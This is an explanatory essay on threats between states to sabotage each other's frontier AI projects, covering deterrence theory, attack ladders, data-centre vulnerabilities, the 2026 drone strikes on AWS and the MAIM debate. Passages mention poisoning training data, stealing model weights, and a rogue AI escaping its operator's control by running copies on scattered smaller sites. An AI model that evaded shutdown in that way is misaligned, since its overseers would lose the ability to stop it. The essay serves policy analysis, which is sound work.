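# Threats to disable a rival's AI: deterrence, pre-emption and the stability of an arms race

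## Deterrence, first strikes and the race for advanced AI

States that compete over advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may threaten to sabotage or destroy each other's most capable AI projects. The best-known proposal for using such threats is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang put forward in March 2025. They argued that no state will dare to bid for AI dominance if it expects its rivals to wreck the attempt. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each of two nuclear powers could destroy the other even after absorbing an attack. Most of the debate about AI sabotage uses terms from that period.

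Deterrence means discouraging an opponent from an act by changing what it expects to happen as a result. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail. NATO, the Western military alliance, stationed armies in West Germany partly to prevent a Soviet invasion from succeeding quickly and easily. Deterrence by punishment leaves the act feasible but makes the opponent suffer for it. American nuclear forces served mainly to deter by punishment. The National Security Archive's *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During the Cold War* (2020) describes an array of weapons meant to deter attack on the United States and its allies with the threat of devastating targets, including civilian populations.

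Threats of punishment can lack credibility, a problem that denial mostly avoids. Retaliating after an attack may bring the victim only further destruction, and an attacker who sees this may not believe the threat. In the 1950s the United States threatened massive nuclear retaliation even for minor aggression, but this threat became much less credible once the Soviet Union could hit American cities in return.

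### Striking second

Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it." Many writers on defence in the late 1950s thought that nuclear peace would maintain itself because both superpowers had the bomb, and Robert Oppenheimer's image of two scorpions in a bottle seemed to confirm this. Wohlstetter replied that they were confusing the possession of weapons with the ability to use them after an enemy attack. A first strike is an opening attack meant to disarm the enemy. Deterrence comes from the victim's ability to retaliate afterwards with a second strike.

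The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to hold off an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter calculated that even if the bombers were kept at ten separate points, in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the bomb crater, the chance of one of them surviving the attack aimed at it would be about one in a million. Buying more bombers would not help much either. A squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and equipment, might cost half a billion dollars over five years, and one missile costing perhaps $16 million could destroy it on the ground. Allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker would still have a cost advantage of about ten to one.

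He listed six hurdles that any retaliatory force must clear, without exception. It has to run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences there and destroy its targets despite shelters.

Mutual assured destruction holds when both sides have forces that clear all six hurdles, so the total number of weapons matters less than the number that would still work after an attack. Wohlstetter compared the opposite case, in which each side could wipe out the other's forces by moving first, to a gun duel in a Western, where whoever shoots first may escape unhurt and whoever waits has little hope of surviving. He also thought that weapons that were both dangerous and exposed would tend to provoke a war. The American Thor and Jupiter missiles planned for Europe, for example, could take part in a surprise attack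 but would probably be too close to the Soviet Union to survive one.

### Crises, build-ups and early attacks

Strategists describe the difference between the gun duel and mutual assured destruction as one of stability. There is crisis stability when neither side gains by striking first in a crisis, and arms-race stability when neither gains by building up faster. James Acton, in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, treats them as the same problem on different timescales, since a state that fears for its weapons may react within hours or over years. In August 1978, for example, two Soviet missile submarines came dangerously close to the American East Coast, and the United States raised the alert at five bomber bases and then dispersed planes from them. An example of the slower reaction began in early 1962, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that Washington had examined a first-strike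 plan during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer. The news appears to have helped push him towards sending missiles to Cuba, and worry about the survival of his forces appears to have helped push him towards a major build-up of long-range weapons.

Some critics reject this way of thinking. They argue that states go to war over politics, and that the hardness of missile silos has little to do with it. Acton accepts that the main causes of war are political, but argues that when relations are already very bad, vulnerable weapons can give a state another reason to attack.

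A state that strikes first may be acting pre-emptively, because an enemy attack seems imminent, or preventively, because it expects the enemy to be stronger later. The first integrated American nuclear war plan, which President Eisenhower approved in the autumn of 1960, included a pre-emptive option alongside the retaliatory ones, according to the National Security Archive's *Launch on Warning Nuclear Strategy and Its Insider Critics* (2019). Commanders wanted that option in case intelligence showed a Soviet attack on the way. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered a preventive attack to destroy China's nuclear facilities before China could test a bomb, because they worried about what it might do with an arsenal years later. The United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

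### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

A side that fears an attack may strike first, so its fear gives the other side a reason to fear it. The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether this could drive two rational opponents into a war that neither wanted. The version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may suspect that the burglar thinks so. Either may then shoot first because he expects the other to fire in self-defence.

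Schelling turned the story into a small game. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth *h*, and suffering one costs *h*. If both attack at once, each gets 0. Each side also knows that there is some probability *P* that the other will attack regardless, through irrationality, by mistake or because it secretly prefers war. A side that waits can then expect (1 − *P*) − *Ph*, and a side that strikes can expect (1 − *P*)*h*. Waiting is better as long as

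*P* < 1 − *h*.

In his example *h* is 0.5. Both players hold back when *P* is 0.2 for each of them, and both attack when it is 0.8 for each. They also both attack when it is 0.8 for only one of them, because the player who would otherwise hold back strikes in self-defence and the other expects this.

In this game, the danger either stays at its original level or jumps to certainty, rather than rising gradually as each side's fear feeds the other's, as in the usual picture of a spiral. Schelling obtained a gradual spiral only when he dropped calculation and let each player grow more nervous on seeing the other's nervousness. It is hard to know which version fits a government in a crisis. Acton complains that Cold War modellers neglected emotion, pressure, bad advice and poor communication because they could not easily quantify them, which is some reason to take the nervous version seriously.

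If a surprise attack succeeds only with probability *Q*, the condition for waiting loosens to *P* < 1 − *Qh*. Schelling concluded from this that a state can gain by becoming visibly worse at surprising its enemy, or even by paying to improve the enemy's alarm system. He compared this to two business partners who distrust each other and keep separate padlocks on one vault, where if one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

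### Decapitation

A nuclear decapitation strike targets the enemy's leadership and command, because an attacker need not destroy every missile if it can stop anyone from ordering their launch. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2019) compares the American command-and-control system to a nervous system whose brain is the president, who alone has the authority to order a launch. Even a small nuclear attack could threaten that system, since the president might be among the targets. According to the National Security Archive, American commanders wanted the option of pre-emptive strikes on Soviet command centres as well as on Soviet weapons.

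Missile submarines solved part of the problem. They are hard to find at sea, so they do well at Wohlstetter's second hurdle, surviving an attack. They do worse at the third, receiving orders to retaliate. Wohlstetter pointed out that an enemy could jam long-distance signals or destroy the communication centres, and submarines that cannot receive orders do not deter an attack.

Governments therefore gave some commanders authority in advance to launch if the leadership was dead or out of reach. Eisenhower began the practice in the United States in the 1950s. Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, thought it unavoidable. In a passage quoted in The Diplomat's *Dr. Strangelove and the Insane Reality of Nuclear Command and Control* (2018), he dismisses the president's briefcase of codes as theatre and argues that deterrence would have no real basis unless officers outside Washington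 could order retaliation. His account is hard to reconcile with the Carnegie Endowment's, in which the president has sole authority, and the question remains unresolved because the current instructions are secret. The Soviet Union went further and built Perimeter, which Western writers call Dead Hand, a partly automatic system for sending launch orders to the missile forces after an attack had killed the leadership.

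Dispersing forces and delegating authority make decapitation less attractive, but as Acton notes, they also raise the chance of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

### An agreement to stay vulnerable

If peace depends on each side's power to retaliate, a good missile defence looks like preparation for an attack, because a state that struck first might hope to shoot down the few missiles its rival had left. The rival would therefore have good reason to build more missiles, enough to overwhelm the defence. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2017) explains that defences can start an arms race in this way.

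In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do almost entirely without such defences. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* allowed each to defend only two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental missiles, with at most 100 interceptors at each. The two areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not grow into a national defence, and a later protocol reduced each side to one area. The permitted defences covered the leadership and some of the retaliatory weapons. Most cities stayed open to attack, and each side knew that the other's surviving missiles would get through. Both also promised not to interfere with the satellites and other means each used to check the other's compliance, and not to impede those checks through deliberate concealment.

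Either party could leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on six months' notice. President George W. Bush gave that notice in December 2001, and the United States withdrew in June 2002, according to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

### How frontier AI is made, and who leads

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable at a given time. Making one requires large industrial facilities. Researchers choose a design, assemble a very large body of text and other data, and train the model on it for weeks or months. Tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, linked in data centres, adjust a huge set of numbers within the model to improve its outputs. Further training on tasks such as programming and mathematics follows. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones. The largest data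 centres need as much electricity as a city, and securing that supply can take years.

Training produces a set of numbers called the model weights. They fit on ordinary storage devices, and whoever copies them has the model, although running it for many users, like training it, takes a large stock of chips. The researchers' knowledge is harder to copy. Much of it is about what failed, and people carry it in their heads when they move between companies.

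At the end of 2026 the United States leads in AI, with China second. The strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Benchmark scores suggest that the best Chinese models with downloadable weights are perhaps three months behind the best public closed models, though this is a rough estimate. It covers only released models, and the leading American companies have stronger ones in house. The Chinese government therefore has to guess or spy to judge how far behind it is.

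### Why a rival's lead might frighten a state

A three-month lead is short in most military competitions, but it could matter much more in the race for advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all of them. AGI may lead to superintelligence through an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human researchers and each generation builds the next. If research sped up with every generation, a state that entered the recursion three months early could be much further ahead by the time its rival began. If shortages of chips or power slowed progress instead, the rival might catch up as usual.

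One fear is that a large enough lead in AI might give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to impose its will on every rival, perhaps even by disarming a nuclear power. A state with this fear has a preventive motive in the Cold War sense, because it has grounds to act before it is too late even if the leading state has no plan to attack anyone. The other fear is that the makers of a very capable AI will fail to control it. That danger does not depend on the leading state's intentions, and it would give a state cause to worry about its own laboratories too.

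Either fear could lead a government to consider attacking a rival's AI projects, and the rival to consider the same. The Cold War offers two conflicting precedents for this mutual vulnerability. Under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the superpowers left their cities largely undefended against missiles and were calmer for it, but they had first gone to great trouble to protect their weapons. Bombers on an open airfield were also vulnerable, and that was a reason to strike first. Vulnerable AI projects might calm a race by making their owners cautious, as the cities did, or inflame it by encouraging a first strike, as the bombers did.

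## What an attack on a rival's AI capability would hit

Whether AI projects resemble the undefended cities or the exposed bombers depends partly on what an attack could destroy and how soon the owner could replace it.

An attack on a rival's AI capability is a deliberate act by one state to destroy, corrupt or disable what another state needs to develop or run its most capable AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls any such act a maiming attack, whether it is covert tampering with a training run or a missile strike. The most ambitious kind is a decapitation strike, which aims to disable the rival's leading AI capability in a single attack. The term comes from nuclear strategy and fits only loosely here, because an AI programme has no single person whose loss would stop it.

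An attack on a rival's AI capability is different from the use of AI as a weapon against a state's leaders or nuclear forces. Hendrycks and colleagues worry, for example, that advanced AI might reveal where missile submarines are hiding. In that example AI is a weapon against the submarines, but the danger to them would give a rival a motive for a maiming attack on the AI itself.

A government disabling a runaway AI system of its own has police, courts and usually a cooperative operator on site, while a foreign attacker has none of these.

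Export controls, such as American limits on selling advanced chips to China, restrict what a rival can build next but don't stop what it has already built from running. That could change with chips that need regular authorisation from their supplier and stop working without it, which Hendrycks and colleagues suggest as a way to hinder smugglers. A supplier that withheld authorisation from chips already running in a rival's data centres would be doing something very close to sabotage.

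### From espionage to open war

Hendrycks and colleagues rank maiming attacks on an escalation ladder from mild to severe. The lowest rung is espionage, in which intelligence agencies read a developer's internal messages, hack its employees' devices and watch its buildings. This damages nothing, but it helps a government judge whether a project is alarming enough to attack and where the project is vulnerable.

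Covert sabotage comes next. Hackers, or insiders whom a foreign state has planted or blackmailed, interfere with the training data, the weights or the manufacture of chips so that the finished model performs worse than expected. Training runs are hard to predict even without interference, so the developer may blame bad luck. Hendrycks and colleagues also put the theft of model weights on this rung, which is odd, because theft closes the gap between two rivals by improving the weaker one's capability, while the owner still has the model.

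In an overt cyberattack, the attacker deletes code or disables a data centre's cooling or power, and accepts that the victim will notice. The next step in escalation is a kinetic attack, which destroys data centres or their power plants with missiles, bombs or drones. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is probably unnecessary, and they urge states to get better at cyberattacks so that they can avoid it. The final step is wider hostilities, meaning attacks on many data centres at once or threats against targets unrelated to AI.

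The rungs are ordered by how provocative they are, not necessarily by how much damage they do. A corrupted training run that nobody discovers for months might harm a developer more than a missile strike on one building. The top rung also involves a different kind of deterrence. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that wrecking an AI project is denial, while attacking unrelated assets is punishment.

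### Data centres as targets

A large data centre is the obvious target, because its location is known and it holds a lot of equipment that is hard to move. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares AI to air power, which also depends on a limited number of fixed sites that an enemy can find.

Their model starts with a cabinet of AI servers, combines cabinets into data centres and adds up the data centres to get a nation's total computing power. A country needs chips, electricity and water to run that equipment, and it also needs data and skilled workers to train new models. Each of these takes a different amount of time to expand, and a shortage of one can hold back the rest. For example, a country with no spare electricity gains nothing from more chips. Each rival can work on its own shortages or try to worsen the other's. An attacker who followed this reasoning would target whatever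 the rival was shortest of and slowest to replace, which might not be the most expensive part of the site.

The model is a diagram of causes and effects without numbers, so it cannot be used to estimate how far a particular attack would set a country back. Clancy and Naugle plan to turn it into a simulation. The current version also leaves out corrupting training data and tampering with chip supplies, two of the main forms of covert sabotage.

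The model is more useful as a guide to scale. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* gives the main figures, including estimates for eleven frontier sites in the United States and China. Project Rainier, the Anthropic and Amazon site in Indiana, has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors, enough to fill nearly 15,000 standard cabinets of 32 processors each. It draws an estimated 751 megawatts, while the OpenAI and Oracle site at Abilene, Texas, draws about 295 megawatts. At a common estimate of at least $50 billion per gigawatt of AI data centre, a site the size of Rainier would cost more than $37 billion to replace.

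### The attacks on Amazon in the Gulf

Until 2026 there was little evidence of what happens when a state attacks data centres. On 1 March that year, the day after the United States and Israel began striking Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division. Another drone came down near a third AWS site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

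Amazon reported that drones had caused structural damage and disrupted power, according to Fortune (2026). The drones also started fires. The authorities cut the electricity, and the water used to put out the fires did more damage, according to the Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. Banking apps and company systems across the region went down.

AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate data centres that back each other up in an accident such as a fire or a power cut. Accidents rarely close two zones at once, but an enemy can deliberately attack more than one. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes took out two of the three zones in the UAE at the same time, which the usual recovery plans did not allow for.

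At the end of April, Amazon expected repairs to take several months (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). More than six months after the attack, the damaged sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline. The Hindustan Times counted over 130 disrupted services in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, with only five restored at each site. In September, AWS gave up on recovering some customers' data (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026). But most customers in the UAE were working again by then. They had restored backups, or copied data they could still reach, and moved to AWS regions elsewhere (Tom's Hardware, *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*).

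The Bahrain outage is weaker evidence than the one in the UAE. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran said in July it had hit Amazon there again with cruise missiles, so the one drone that landed nearby may not account for the whole six months. In both countries, Amazon was also trying to make repairs while still within range of the attacker. Repairs might go faster at a site outside that range, such as one in Indiana.

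These were also ordinary cloud facilities, far smaller than the sites that train frontier models. A bank could replace its lost servers in Abu Dhabi by renting others in Europe, but an AI developer would struggle to find enough idle processors anywhere to replace the equivalent of 471,000 high-end ones.

In April Iran threatened a bigger target, the $30 billion Stargate data centre in the UAE, part of a complex where OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant. Iran did not carry out the threat, but by September OpenAI had still not signed a lease, and the Hindustan Times describes the deal as apparently stalled. The article does not prove that Iran caused the delay, though it quotes an internet analyst, Doug Madory, who compares data centres to ships in the Strait of Hormuz, where hitting two keeps the others away. If Madory is right, an attacker can slow the building of data centres it has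 not attacked.

### Power and cooling

Cutting off a site's electricity might be easier than wrecking the building. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a report from Brown University, concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut power to a system that had escaped its operator's control. The obstacles are mainly legal, as Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) notes, and a foreign attacker would ignore the law.

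The attacker would still face the physical obstacles. In two recent incidents, data centres lost their connection to the grid and kept running on backup power. Colgan and colleagues add that if copies of a system are already running on other machines, shutting down one site does not stop the system. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so a copy could run at sites that are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect than the one where it was trained.

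Some new data centres will hardly use the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports 12 projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that are meant to generate most of their own electricity. A regional blackout would not stop them, although their power plants are fixed targets too. When the gas turbines at a small off-grid data centre in Virginia went down for 24 hours in July 2026, the site switched to diesel generators.

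Backup power protects a data centre better against a short outage than a long one. Colgan and colleagues had in mind an emergency in which every hour counts, but an attacker trying to spoil a training project has months, and few large sites could run on diesel for that long. According to 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build*, a new AI data centre can be running in a year, while the infrastructure to power it can take a decade. Repairing a damaged power plant should be much quicker than building a new one, so a decade is about the longest delay an attacker could hope for.

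Racks of AI chips that draw more than 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling, and if it fails the operator has to shut them down, even if generators are still supplying power. Pumps and pipes are presumably easier to replace than chips, so an attack on cooling alone would probably disable the site for less time than one that burned the servers.

### Chips, weights and people

An attack on the chip supply would leave a rival's existing data centres running but deprive it of new chips for expansion and repairs. It would also make an attack on data centres more effective, because the owner could not easily replace the destroyed chips. Replacing TSMC's factories, which are largely in Taiwan, would take years. The company announced its first plant in Arizona in 2020 and began volume production there only in late 2024. Factories elsewhere could not quickly make up the loss. But the attack would also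 hurt every country that buys TSMC's chips, probably including the attacker, and industries far removed from AI.

Model weights are much easier to replace. Deleting them achieves little if the developer has one good copy somewhere else. The same is true of training data. In the UAE, for example, the data that AWS could not recover was data that customers had kept in a single zone.

Corruption is harder to deal with, because the backups may contain it too. MIRI argues that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to the last good version, losing only the work done since. That should work if the damage shows up early and is in the weights, but less well if the fault is in the training data, because the same data would spoil the next attempt until somebody found it. Help Net Security mentions research in which the number of corrupted samples needed to compromise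 a model stayed nearly the same however large the training set was.

Backups do not protect against theft. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that companies could stop a determined superpower from stealing their model weights without years of extreme effort, and they think that effort would drive away much of the foreign talent American laboratories depend on.

Researchers take the longest to train, but the ladder treats them mainly as sources of information or as people to pressure into sabotage, and does not list killing them. A state could disrupt a laboratory for some time by frightening its staff or recruiting a few of them. Removing their knowledge would be harder, since colleagues and rival companies share much of it. As AI systems take over more of the research, losing researchers may also matter less and losing chips may matter more, because those systems run on chips.

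### Burying the data centres

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state has almost no hope of protecting its data centres by putting them underground. Data centres above ground currently have no defence against hypersonic missiles, they write, but building deep underground can take three to five times as long as building normally. They also expect it to cost several hundred billion dollars, and they foresee serious difficulty in cooling the world's largest computer below ground or adding chips to it later. Insiders and hackers could still get at the project, and an enemy could sabotage it during the long construction.

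The estimate that an AI data centre would take three to five times as long to build underground has no stated source or calculation, but it is plausible as a rough guess. If an ordinary data centre takes about a year, a buried one would take three to five, and the extra two to four years would be ruinous for a government that thinks the race will be decided sooner. However, the multiplier applies to construction, which is often not what delays a project. Where a site has to wait many years for a power supply, builders could dig during the wait, and burial might add little to the total time.

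A few hundred billion dollars for a protected national project looks less forbidding than it did in 2025. Amazon alone has committed $220 billion to infrastructure in 2026, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). The sum is still enormous, but a rich state could afford it.

Partial protection can also be useful. Officials in the UAE have suggested putting data centres underground and placing drone defences beside those above ground. Such measures might have saved the Amazon sites from Iranian drones, but they would do much less against a major power's missiles. Even a deeply buried data centre needs power and cooling, and some of that equipment would probably remain on the surface. Burial is possible for a state that starts early and expects a long race, but it offers little to one that has just discovered that its leading project is in danger.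 The history of missile defence suggests that burial would alarm a rival rather than calm it.

### Stopping a programme or slowing it

Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state bidding for an AI monopoly must assume that its competitors will disable the project before it is nearly complete. An essay from MIRI replies that sabotage would probably only delay the project. Developers can go back to an earlier version of a model, and their hardware is spread among different places and organisations, so an attack is unlikely to reach all of it before somebody responds. The essay's author has also seen tabletop exercises in which players representing the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both countries usually continued at a slower pace, and neither cyberwarfare nor even missile strikes stopped development in any of the games. The author admits that the sample is small.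 The results of such games also depend heavily on how much damage the organisers assume an attack does.

The damage from an attack depends on how concentrated the programme is. Suppose a developer keeps a fifth of its chips at one site and an attack closes that site for six months, about as long as the outage in the Gulf had lasted by September. The developer loses the equivalent of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 months of its total computing. But if its most important training run needs the whole site and cannot move, that run stops for the full six months.

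Stopping a programme altogether means attacking again before the owner has recovered. If each attack costs the rival *D* months of progress and the attacks come every *T* months, the rival still advances by *T* − *D* months between one attack and the next. It comes to a standstill only if

*D* ≥ *T*.

If each closure set the developer back 1.2 months, the attacker would have to close another site of that size about every five weeks, which amounts to keeping all of the developer's sites shut at once. Meanwhile, the developer would disperse its chips and order more. A state could perhaps manage this against a small country. Against the United States or China, it would require a sustained campaign at the top of the escalation ladder while the victim retaliated with force.

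MIRI's technical argument is therefore stronger, though the two positions are closer than they look. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff to postpone superintelligence, and they do not think it can last for decades. A delay can also matter a great deal. A country that is three months ahead falls three months behind if an attack sets it back six months, unless it has done the same to its rival.

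An attack achieves much less once the rival has finished training. Before that, wrecking the data centre can delay the model. Afterwards, copies of the weights may be stored in several places, and the model can run on far fewer machines than were needed to train it.

An intelligence recursion is a partial exception. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate it with 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at a hundred times human speed, which would require a great many chips. Destroying those chips would slow the research even if every copy of the weights survived. It would not erase what the systems had already discovered, and if they had found a way to train powerful models on far fewer chips, the attacker would have to find many more sites the next time.

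## The argument that threats of sabotage deter a race

A threat of attack can deter a rival even if the attack would only delay its AI programme. A government that expects to lose its lead whenever it gets close to superintelligence may decide that racing for dominance is a waste of money. Hendrycks and colleagues based MAIM on this reasoning.

The argument starts from two dangers: a rival that controls its superintelligence could dominate everyone else, and a rival that loses control of it could endanger everyone. Either outcome threatens other states, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to act before the project is finished. They also think sabotage is fairly easy, so any state that finds a project intolerable can disable it. A government that understands this has no good reason to begin one. Deterrence therefore requires no treaty, as long as governments recognise the position they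 are in.

America's allies might not mind American dominance much, but Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that even allies would have reason to fear a loss of control over AI. A government that shared this fear would stop its own project without any threat from abroad. The threat of sabotage is needed when governments disagree about the odds of losing control, or when one of them accepts bad odds because losing the race seems worse. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials in a race would tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control. Before the first atomic test, by contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere.

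MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial, and a simple calculation shows how reliable the denial has to be. Suppose that a bid for dominance costs *C*, that success is worth *V*, and that rivals stop the project with probability *s*. The bid is worth making if

(1 − *s*)*V* > *C*.

A government that values dominance at twenty times the cost of attempting it will go ahead unless its rivals are at least 95% likely to stop the attempt. The risks of war and of losing control would lower that threshold, but the more a government values dominance, the more likely sabotage must be to succeed in order to deter the attempt.

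### The strategies they reject

Hendrycks and colleagues offer MAIM as an alternative to three strategies. One is to leave AI developers alone, with no compulsory testing, no export controls on chips and no limits on publishing model weights. Its supporters think AI helps defenders more than attackers, so wide access is safe. Hendrycks and colleagues disagree, because an engineered virus could spread long before anyone had a cure, and the software that runs power grids and water systems can go unpatched for years.

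Another strategy is a voluntary moratorium, in which the major powers stop development once a model shows a dangerous ability, such as skilled hacking. But armed forces want exactly those abilities. Without a way to check compliance, each side would also suspect the other of continuing in secret.

The last is to seek a monopoly. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues picture a compound in the American desert, full of AI chips and staffed by top researchers, many of them inevitably Chinese nationals. It would be easy to spot by satellite, and China would have strong reasons to attack it.

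*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes combining mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) with efforts to keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and rogue states, and investment in domestic chip-making and military strength.

Their objection to a moratorium applies only to a voluntary one. Two years earlier, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had called in TIME for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, backed by force. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, the others should be willing to destroy the cluster by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. He later explained that he meant the risk of nuclear retaliation, and that he opposed using nuclear weapons first. He also insisted that governments should announce such threats clearly in advance.

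Yudkowsky's proposal is a forerunner of MAIM, but it was not meant to keep a balance between competitors, because he expected superintelligence to kill everyone no matter who built it. Under his proposal, the countries making the threat would already have stopped their own large training runs. His precedent was Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the airstrike is a weak precedent for a strike on the United States or China.

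### Pre-emption in place of retaliation

The resemblance between the names MAIM and mutual assured destruction caused some confusion. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the two and warned in their conclusion that a state seeking a monopoly could expect a "retaliatory response." Critics then asked whether MAIM met the requirements of nuclear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), doubted that a victim of AI attacks could be sure who was responsible or still be able to strike back.

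Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this was the wrong test, because MAIM rests on pre-emption. Under MAIM, a state responds to a project that it regards as an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack as it would under mutual assured destruction. They compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. A state therefore doesn't need a protected second-strike force to disable a rival's project. It can also stay anonymous, since the prospect of sabotage may discourage a developer even if the developer could never prove who was responsible.

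In the Cold War sense, most of this sabotage would be preventive rather than pre-emptive, because the attacker fears what the rival will be able to do later. The original paper's abstract uses the phrase "preventive sabotage". The difference matters because a preventive attacker has to act on a forecast, and might destroy a project that would never have produced superintelligence.

The reply answers the objection about retaliation, but anonymity makes sabotage harder to use as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to signal growing alarm through sabotage, starting with mild attacks. Covert sabotage can delay a project, but it doesn't warn a developer who blames the failed training run on bad luck. The victim has to notice the sabotage, and probably has to know roughly who did it and why.

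### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM is the default but that states must work to maintain it. They propose that states agree not to fortify their data centres, an agreement modelled on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, because even a rumour of fortification could alarm a rival. They also want each state to explain its escalation ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a war.

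Their call for better cyberattacks is also meant to keep the standoff stable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) write in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became very resistant to hackers and other saboteurs, deterrence would depend on missile threats alone, which they consider dangerously unstable.

Another proposal is to build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people. This could also make an attack more likely, because leaders may find it easier to order a strike on a remote site. Controls on chip smuggling are meant to keep large stocks of chips away from regimes too reckless for threats to deter. Inspections would help a state distinguish a superintelligence project from a data centre that runs ordinary consumer services. AI systems might carry out these inspections and report only whether the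 site complied.

Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches, which several states could use together to halt a project, but do not explain how these would work. Barnett and Scher (2025) develop a similar idea in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Their off-switch is a set of technical, legal and institutional arrangements for monitoring AI development and stopping it on demand, and they want governments to build it long before they need it.

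Some of these measures conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that developers protect their models against well-financed terrorists but not against the most capable states. Barnett and Scher, who write for MIRI, think this requirement makes deterrence fragile. Security has to be strong enough to keep the models from terrorists, yet weak enough for governments to watch and sabotage each other's projects. It is hard to see how a company could keep its security at that level for years, especially if AI greatly improves both hacking and defence.

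Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as a temporary step towards an agreement. They hope that states will accept inspections to reduce the risk of being attacked, grow richer from ordinary uses of AI and become less hostile. Several countries could then supervise a slow intelligence recursion and share the benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a halt unless they could detect cheating and stop it.

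### Three premises and a product

Oscar Delaney (2025), in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), broke the argument into three premises and estimated how likely each was. He assumed for simplicity that the United States leads and China is the potential attacker. The roles could be reversed, and he thinks that Russia might have even more reason to attack, because it cannot otherwise compete. His premises are roughly these:

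1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
2. If so, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (60%).
3. If China does attack, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying the estimates gives

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252,

or about a 25% chance that the whole sequence happens.

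Delaney justifies multiplying the probabilities by calling the premises largely independent. The multiplication doesn't require independence if each figure is the probability of a premise given that the earlier ones are true, which is how he words them. But his last figure, 60%, might be a judgement about how likely the United States is to back down in general, whether or not the earlier premises are true.

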